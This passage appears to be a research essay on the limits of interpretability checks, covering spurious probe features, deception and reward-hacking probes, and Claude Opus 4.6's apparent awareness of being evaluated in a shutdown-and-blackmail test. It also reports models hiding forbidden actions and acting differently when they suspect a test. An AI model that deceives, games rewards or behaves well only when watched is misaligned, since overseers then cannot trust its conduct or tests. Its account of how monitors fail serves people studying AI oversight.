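Editing the neuron wouldn't show which reading is correct, because under both readings the neuron makes the translation masculine. Either way, switching it off should remove the masculine words and switching it on should bring them back. The readings differ on what in the input activates the neuron, so the auditor also has to change the input sentences.

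The auditor needs to test both missing combinations, the male nurse and the female doctor. If the neuron stays inactive for the male nurse, it might detect doctors in general or only male doctors, and testing the female doctor distinguishes the two. If the neuron is active in both new cases, it may respond to either property.

Lee and colleagues' sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender. The model translates it with the masculine "El doctor", which looks like bias. But Spanish has to mark a gender and uses the masculine as a default, so the model might produce "El doctor" even if the neuron detects only men and stays inactive. Measuring the neuron's activation would then be informative, even though the translation isn't.

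The example is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often real neurons are ambiguous in this way. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which an obvious shortcut explained little. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On some popular datasets, models could often get the answer from just one of the two sentences, but models trained on both didn't necessarily rely on that shortcut. Finding a correlate in the data gives an auditor a rival explanation to test, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the correlate.

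### Probes that looked for knowledge and found bananas

Researchers would like a probe that detects whether a model takes a statement to be true. Labels are a problem, because people can label only what they themselves believe. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to do without them. For each yes/no question, it takes one text that ends in "Yes", x⁺, and one that ends in "No", x⁻. It then trains a linear probe p that assigns each text a number between 0 and 1, using this loss for each question:

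[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is small if one of the numbers is close to 0, which discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. CCS was based on the hope that few features other than the model's knowledge would behave like this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes/no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss therefore can't be used to distinguish this probe from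 one that detects truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

Researchers gave Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind language model, film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, the probes predicted the right answer well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number now identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods, one that sorts activations into two clusters and one that splits them along their main axis of variation, also mostly picked up the word. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but less prominently than "Banana"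 from "Shed".

Real datasets don't contain anything as obvious as a random "Banana", so the researchers also tested a more plausible competing feature. They told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. Another experiment involved sorting texts by topic, and the prompt described only Alice's general position, in the same words every time. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies, where it was wrong, while the probes did relatively well on other topics.

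Random assignment made these failures visible. If Alice had always been right, a probe for her opinion would have looked like a perfect truth probe. The human simulator in the vault example causes the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect better unsupervised methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

The results have limits. The models are old, and in one trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Labels would also have helped, but only because the researchers had made Alice's opinions random, so they didn't predict a review's sentiment.

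### Labels that depend on the dataset

Even a dataset that nobody has tampered with can mislead an interpreter. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron often had an obvious theme within one dataset, but could have a different theme in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. This would help explain why annotators found patterns along random directions in BERT about as often as along single coordinates.

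Suppose that in an encyclopedia, the sentences that most activate a neuron are all about battles, while in a collection of online questions they are all about exams. Someone who saw only the encyclopedia would label the neuron "warfare". That label might be wrong, or it might describe a narrow case of something broader, such as contests. Before trusting the label, an auditor could test whether it predicts the neuron's activity on a different kind of text.

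Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which a "refusal" feature that researchers identified in chat-formatted text did not generalize to ordinary web text. An auditor who tested the feature only on chats would not have seen this failure.

In Shone and Dunlap's tests on newer models, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search. The keyword comparison helps rule out the possibility that the neurons respond only to obvious words. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though part of the classifiers' advantage may come from features that correlate with harmfulness in the labelled data.

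### Later probes for truth and deception

More recent probes for deception use labels and score much better. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple contrasts, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic cases, including one in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats. The researchers still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

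That false-alarm rate is also consistent with a probe that detects text *about* deception. Ordinary chats rarely mention fraud or secrets, so such a probe would rarely flag them either. A better test would run the probe on an honest answer about a famous fraud and on a lie about something mundane, such as whether the model had read a file.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors on a wider range of cases, using lies and honest answers from four open models in seven datasets. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone didn't reveal whether the model was lying. One would expect this if the detectors relied partly on cues in the text. These are also the cases where an auditor most needs to look inside the model.

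Probes for cheating raise the same question. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and describes probes that detect it in real time. That signal might represent the intention to cheat, a very hard task, or a visible flaw in the scoring. Testing the probes on honest solutions to hard tasks with obvious loopholes would help separate these possibilities. A correlate might work just as well for catching cheating in familiar settings, but the difference would matter more if someone used the probe to establish what the model intended.

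### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the test reveals little about how it will behave in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

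Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such readings reflect the model's credence that someone is evaluating it. They can't observe that credence, so they varied conditions that should affect it and checked whether the readings changed as expected.

For each transcript, they ran the NLA on the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A language-model grader then judged whether each explanation indicated awareness, and one that did was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

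A transcript is flagged if the grader flags even one of its 50 explanations, so small error rates add up. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The agreement figure alone can't show that the measure works, so the researchers needed transcripts from real use for comparison.

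The researchers compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with conversations from actual use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and they took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

Two out of 50 gives only a rough baseline. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly different from the rate on ordinary coding work. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can respond to tests as a topic even when the conversation isn't a test. The researchers also used ordinary user traffic as a control and, as a harder comparison, traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get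 around the model's safeguards. Readings on these controls were low but not zero.

They built steering vectors by subtracting activations on a matched control prompt from activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested. Adding the vectors raised the readings on all six evaluations, and subtracting them lowered the readings, even on multiple-choice tests where the model never mentioned an evaluation. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment on nine alignment evaluations. Six showed almost no sign of awareness to begin with. On the other three, stronger negative steering steadily reduced both the readings and the model's remarks about tests.

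Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic lowered the readings or left them about the same, though several of the differences were within noise. Claude rewrote only the user prompts, because many system prompts contained tool descriptions that the evaluations needed.

The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which the model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the readings were lower than the rate of such remarks. Sampling explains part of this. If a remark takes up 1% of a long response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But even explanations of tokens right next to the remarks didn't indicate awareness of a test, so the measure can also miss suspicion that the model has stated.

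Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the readings and the model's credence are "directionally related", but they give no evidence that the measure is calibrated. They flag a transcript if any of its 50 explanations indicates awareness, a rule they describe as arbitrary.

### Whether the state is a belief

Šekrst and Geld argue that their objection to the realism edits applies to all three manipulations. They accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but that state might track artificial prompts or benchmark formatting instead of being the model's belief that it is being tested.

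The objection is strong against two of the manipulations. Evaluations differ from real conversations in wording, layout and subject, and the realism edits changed those features. The researchers' published examples of explanations counted as awareness strengthen the objection. One described a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions), and another a prompt "consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a coding benchmark). The grader was supposed to ignore explanations that only described a task's format, but its developers found this distinction the hardest part to get right. A model can recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it, just as a tutor can recognise an exam question a student brings in.

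Formatting explains the steering result less well. The vectors came from a statement about testing and a matched control, so they shouldn't contain much information about the layout of a benchmark. Adding one would be unlikely to raise the readings if the state tracked only layout. But a somewhat broader explanation can account for all three results. The model might have a state for anything to do with tests, which responds to exam formats, benchmark names and statements about testing, without representing whether the current conversation is a test. This would also explain the two flagged conversations about designing evaluations.

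The activation might also represent only an exam-like format, and the verbalizer might add the idea of an evaluation because it has learned that language models are often tested with such questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbalizer is less likely to guess this way than a model asked a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives a single activation instead of the whole conversation. But an activation that encodes "multiple-choice chemistry question" may still be enough for a guess.

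The difference matters when a team makes its prompts more realistic until the readings disappear. If the readings track belief, the model has stopped suspecting a test, but if they track style, the team has only removed the style and the model may still suspect a test for some other reason.

### A test that separates style from belief

Most published comparisons contrast artificial prompts that were tests with natural prompts that were not. The missing cases are artificial prompts that the model has reason to think are real, and natural prompts that it has reason to think are tests.

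Suppose an auditor writes each request in two styles, as a formal multiple-choice question and as a casual message. Before each version, the model reads a file containing one of two notes. One note says the request belongs to this month's evaluation set. The other says a customer sent the request and it doesn't belong to this month's evaluation set. Both notes mention an evaluation, so a state that responds to the topic should respond to both.

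| Style | Source according to the note | If the state tracks belief | If it tracks style | If it tracks the topic of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | Evaluation | High | High | High |
| Exam question | Customer | Low | High | High |
| Casual message | Evaluation | High | Low | High |
| Casual message | Customer | Low | Low | High |

Now suppose that the measure flags 60%, 45%, 20% and 5% of transcripts in these four conditions, in the order of the table. To find the effect of the note, the auditor averages over the two styles:

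(60 + 20)/2 − (45 + 5)/2 = 15 percentage points

Averaging over the two notes gives the effect of style:

(60 + 45)/2 − (20 + 5)/2 = 40 percentage points

In this invented result, the readings depend on what the model has reason to believe, but much more on how the prompt looks. An auditor who compared only exam questions from the evaluation with casual messages from customers would have found a difference of 55 points, which is the sum of the two effects. More transcripts from those two conditions could not separate the effects. With 50 transcripts in each of the four conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the note would run from about 3 to 27 points, so a real study would need more transcripts.

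A harder problem is making sure that the model believes the notes. Real requests seldom come with an assurance that they are real, so the customer note might make the model suspicious. Indirect evidence would be better, such as a long and consistent history of orders and complaints for the customer. The auditor also needs to check the model's belief without using the verbalizer. One option is to copy each conversation and ask the model in the copy whether the request came from an evaluation. The answer may be dishonest, or may draw on inferences that the model hadn't made earlier, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. But if the notes don't change the answers at all, they may not have changed the model's belief, and it would prove little if the readings didn't change either.

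Another way to create natural-looking tests is to train a copy of the model on documents saying that requests with an order number ending in 7 come from an evaluation. The prompts then don't need to mention testing. The verbalizer must be built from the model as it was before this extra training, or it might recognise the order number and conclude by itself that the request comes from an evaluation.

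If the readings do follow belief, an intervention can test whether the model acts on the state. The auditor would need a behaviour that reliably differs between the two notes, such as how often the model takes a forbidden shortcut. The auditor could then copy the activation from a casual message with the evaluation note into the run on the same message with the customer note. If the model acts on the state, its behaviour should shift towards what it does in a test. Style can't cause the shift, because both runs use the same casual message. The notes still differ slightly in wording, and swapping activations between two differently worded customer notes would show how much that matters.

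### How far Anthropic relies on such tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to include NLA checks for unspoken evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits. By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey reports that the interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. More generally, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

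Even so, the need for them is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey cites a similar finding by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which its models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

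A monitor that flags transcripts for human review can be useful even if it detects a correlate, as long as the correlate keeps accompanying the behaviour. But an investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey puts it, and there a correlate can lead to the wrong explanation. For example, an investigator might conclude that a model broke a rule because it believed it was in a test, when the state in question only registered test-like wording. The developer may then fix the wording of its tests and leave the cause of the behaviour in place.

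## What a passed check does not prove

Passing a well-designed test favors a reading over every rival reading that predicted a different result. It does not make the reading any more likely relative to rivals that predicted the same result, and neither does repeating the test.

### Readings that make the same predictions

A test consists of an input and an edit to the model's activations, where the edit may be "none". Let I be the set of tests an auditor can run, and let P_R(y | i) be the probability that reading R gives to result y in test i. Readings R and S are equivalent relative to I if:

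P_R(y | i) = P_S(y | i) for every test i in I and every result y

Tests from I then leave the likelihood ratio between R and S unchanged, although both readings may gain on other rivals.

All the readings equivalent to R make up its equivalence class. Adding a new kind of test to the set I can split the class but can't enlarge it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but bringing a magnet close does, even though the filings haven't changed.

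A quantity is identifiable if the available tests determine its value, which requires every reading that survives them to imply the same value. An auditor can therefore establish some things without knowing which reading is right. Suppose that "Russian speaker" and "text translated from Russian" have both survived as readings of a direction. The auditor may still know how often removing the direction switches the reply to English on messages like those tested. But the two readings imply different predictions about how the model will treat a Russian speaker who writes directly in English, so that behavior is not identifiable.

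Variety in the data can matter more than quantity. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts and, under certain assumptions, provably recover the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder can't separate them, and adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help.

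### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search swaps activations along learned directions. In effect, it rotates each activation into new coordinates, makes the swap, and rotates the result back. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function from activations to new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it.

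The earlier network adds three whole numbers, a, b and c. One program adds a and b first, and another adds b and c first. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7), swapping in the first program's partial sum from the source should give 9 + 3 = 12, while swapping in the second's should give 1 + 12 = 13. With an unrestricted map, the network can pass the tests for both programs, even though their different predictions should let a swap reject at least one.

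The proof needs five assumptions:

- It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for all finite texts.
- Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, there must be activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one neuron per layer unused.
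- The network must solve the task on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be unable to produce some outputs.

The proof builds the map φ one layer at a time. It gives each activation that occurs before a swap a set of coordinates, each unique to that activation, so any one coordinate identifies the activation and the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far. A swap mixes coordinates from two runs into a combination that never occurs without a swap, and φ has to turn this combination back into an activation. The combination determines the algorithm's answer, so φ can send it to any unused activation that makes the network give that answer. These never run out, because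 the combinations are countable and the suitable activations are uncountable. In the adding example, the map for one program would send the combination to an activation that leads to 12, and the map for the other would send it to one that leads to 13. The partial sums are in the map, and the network need not compute either of them.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and the map in its proof amounts to memorising every answer. To find out whether they could learn one in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks as maps, using the name task from the GPT-2 experiments and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Interchange accuracy reached 100% on held-out sentences even when the Pythia models had random weights. The theorem assumes that the model can do the task, but models with random weights can't, so this result goes further than the theorem.

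The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, including before the first step. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model. An auditor who used the eight-layer map would have concluded that the model followed the algorithm all along.

Not every match was easy to learn. On a task comparing pairs of vectors, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were too small. The maps for the name task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. This second failure is more useful to auditors because an ordinary held-out test would have missed it.

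### What justifies restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, rules out the construction in the proof. This restriction is reasonable if the network stores the variable linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map may miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks stored sequences non-linearly.

We can't use the swaps to decide which maps to allow, because their results depend on that choice. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the name task, since those maps scored higher as the model got better at the task. But they write that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that these maps too had learned part of the task. They advise deciding case by case.

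Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. If any correspondence between an object's physical states and a program's states counts as running the program, even a rock runs a great many programs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the best guide to which correspondences should count is how well the resulting account generalises and predicts. A researcher can therefore choose a kind of map without first proving that networks are linear, fit it on some cases and test whether it predicts cases of a different kind. The powerful maps for the name task failed such a test.

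A linear map can also pass for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment in which a language model has one extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and no later layer reads it. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), where the first number is gender and the second is grammatical number, and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). Replacing the first sentence's component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the second sentence's adds (3, 3) and produces (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are". This makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

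The edit alone would not expose this particular mistake, but ordinary prompts would, because the unedited model writes "is" after both sentences. The edit uses a number direction that the model normally uses, unlike the dormant directions in the earlier dispute over interpretability illusions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such spurious features in trained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map therefore makes an accidental pass less likely, but a researcher still has to check whether what activates the claimed feature also produces its claimed effect in the unedited model.

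### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a tiny network can have many explanations that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list every circuit in it.

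They first deleted parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, or 45,543 across all the circuits. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where swaps gave exactly the results each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 places.

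Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm passed from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

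These totals need some care. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so two explanations have few chances to disagree. The 45,543 labelled circuits didn't have to pass any swaps, so the 159 are more relevant to interventions. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network could contain two working copies. Their way of counting doesn't affect the finding that two different algorithms both passed perfectly.

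Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to discard an explanation. They are more hopeful about stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

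Joshi and colleagues' answer is to report the whole equivalence class instead of picking one member. For the XOR network, a researcher could report that it computes XOR and that both algorithms fit the swaps, without claiming to know which one it uses. The location of a variable is a separate claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not determine where in the network each variable is.

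*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that make the criteria stricter in another way. They require an explanation to have a step matching each successive part of the network. Translating a part's activations into the explanation's terms should give the value that the matching step computes. Replacing the part with that step, and translating the result back, should leave the network's output almost unchanged. An explanation that reaches the right answer through a wrong intermediate step can fail these checks even if it predicts every output. But the researcher still chooses the translations, which again raises the question of how complicated they may be.

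### When two readings disagree

The worry that an interpreter has named the wrong concept covers three situations, and a check can do something different in each.

| Where the two readings disagree | Example | What a check can do |
|---|---|---|
| In a test the auditor can run now | A probe might detect anger or capital letters | Reject at least one reading |
| Only in tests that nobody can run yet | A reporter might translate the predictor's knowledge or simulate a human onlooker | Reject neither, though the auditor can work out where they would disagree |
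| In no possible test | Two exact descriptions of one circuit | Nothing, because they make the same predictions |

Geiger and colleagues give an example of the last situation. A circuit receives two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, holds the final answer, which the output copies. The circuit could also be described as storing whether the second pair matches, because D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when it does.

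For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. Suppose a researcher sets D₂ to 1. According to the first description, the output copies D₂ and becomes 1. According to the second, D₁ and D₂ are now equal, so the circuit represents both pairs as matching and the output becomes 1. The two descriptions agree on every other input and edit because each is an exact, reversible translation of the other, so no experiment could show that the second is false. The first may still be more convenient, since changing D₁ alters one variable in the first description and two in the second.

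### Whether a difference that never shows matters

In a philosophical puzzle about misrepresentation, part of an observer's brain responds to horses and, one dark night, to a cow. It might be a horse detector that misfired, or a detector of horses and of cows at night that worked correctly. Both descriptions fit the record of what has activated it, but only the first implies an error. This seems to count against the pragmatist view that if two readings agree on every possible test, choosing between them is only a choice of words.

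The pragmatist can reply that the descriptions differ in what the observer should expect next. If the observer expects a horse and is surprised when a torch reveals horns, the response was a mistake. If the observer was equally prepared for brown fur or black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" is the better description. Once we know all such expectations, the word "really" adds nothing. A similar test would work on a model with a "deception" feature that also activates on fiction. If activating the feature makes the model treat a short story as an attempt to mislead someone, the response to fiction is an error, judged by how the model itself uses the feature. If later layers process stories and lies differently, the label "deception" was too narrow.

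An opponent could appeal to purpose instead. A heart that fails to pump blood is defective because evolution shaped hearts to pump blood, and training might likewise give part of a network a job it can fail at. It is unclear how often this is true of single components, because training rewards the output of the whole network. A network could recognise objects well with units that respond to horses, cows at night and submarines, if it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement.

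Even where a component does have a purpose, the claim may be testable. Joshi and colleagues count changes to a model's weights as interventions, so an auditor could train a copy of the model further on tasks that penalize confusing fiction with deception. If the response to fiction is an error, training should tend to remove it, whereas a category needed for other tasks should survive. The result wouldn't be decisive, because training can also change what a component is for, but the two readings would no longer predict the same results.

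The pragmatist is therefore right about readings that agree on every possible test, but it is hard to know which readings do. We can prove it for the four-bit circuit because the whole circuit and both descriptions are written down. Nobody can do this for "the model believes it is being tested" and all its rivals. When someone says that the difference between two such readings doesn't matter, they usually mean that nobody has yet found a test that tells them apart.

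### Situations that nobody can test yet

The readings that disagree only in future tests probably matter most for safety. People look inside models partly because they can't safely create the situations that worry them most. Suppose a model avoids harmful shortcuts, and an interpreter reads one of its states as "this would harm someone". A rival reading is "someone would notice the harm". The two agree in every test where people can see the harm, including any test graded by looking for harm. They disagree when the model is sure that nobody will notice, and it may be hard to make a capable model sure of that in a test. The simulator in the vault example is dangerous for the same reason.

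Smaller versions of this failure are already common. Joshi and colleagues cite methods that passed their original tests but failed under new conditions: edits to a model's stored facts stopped working on paraphrases, steering vectors had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes failed when the data changed.

No set of tests can rule out every rival to a reading, because one can always invent another that agrees with it on every test so far and differs later. The same is true of every scientific theory, and scientists don't usually worry about it. An auditor can concentrate on rivals that training could plausibly have produced. For example, training penalises harm that people notice, so it could plausibly teach a model to track whether people will notice harm. It provides no comparable pressure to track harm until a particular date and something else afterwards.

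Without running the missing test, an auditor can still hold out a whole kind of situation, as Sutter and colleagues did with names. For example, the auditor could fit the interpreter on conversations and test it on long tasks with tools. Success is evidence that the reading generalises across one large gap, but the gap between tests and real use might be larger or of a different kind. The auditor can also extend a reading beyond the tests by making an assumption such as linearity, but the conclusion is then only as secure as the assumption.

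An auditor can put off choosing between the two readings if the model would be safe to use for the task under either. If it would be safe under only one, the decision to deploy it has to account for the probability of the other. For example, an auditor whose tests can't separate the readings, and who gives the unsafe one a 10% chance of being true, should ask whether deployment is acceptable at those odds.

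### Usefulness and understanding

Whether a passed check is good enough depends on what the reading is for. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should judge their methods by results on well-chosen practical tasks that bring them closer to an ultimate goal. Judged this way, an explanation gets no credit for merely sounding good, and any of the many explanations of the XOR network will do if it helps with the task.

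Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task matters only if it carries over to the goal. If two internal explanations would both produce success on the task but only one would produce it in real use, passing the task doesn't provide the assurance people wanted. They accept that a reading can be useful without describing the model's own computation. In the final layers of the shape-counting model, for example, probes could read the count from patches that no longer affected the answer. Such a probe recovers the count well, but it would mislead someone who took it as an explanation of how the model reaches its answer.

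Understanding here means knowing enough about why a reading works to predict when it will stop working. This is also a kind of usefulness, but one that extends to situations outside the tests. Understanding comes in degrees, and Joshi and colleagues suggest how much different tasks require. Classification with a linear probe requires knowing the model's variables only up to a linear remixing. Steering may require only the right group of directions, even if the researcher can't tell the concepts within it apart. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual variable.

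By this standard, a team that uses a reading to decide which transcripts people should review first may need very little understanding, because the reviewers will catch many of the reading's mistakes and the team can keep measuring its error rate. A team that cites the same reading as a reason to stop reviewing needs to know what the model will do when nobody is checking. The reading may have the same record on reviewed transcripts whether it is right or wrong about that unchecked behavior.
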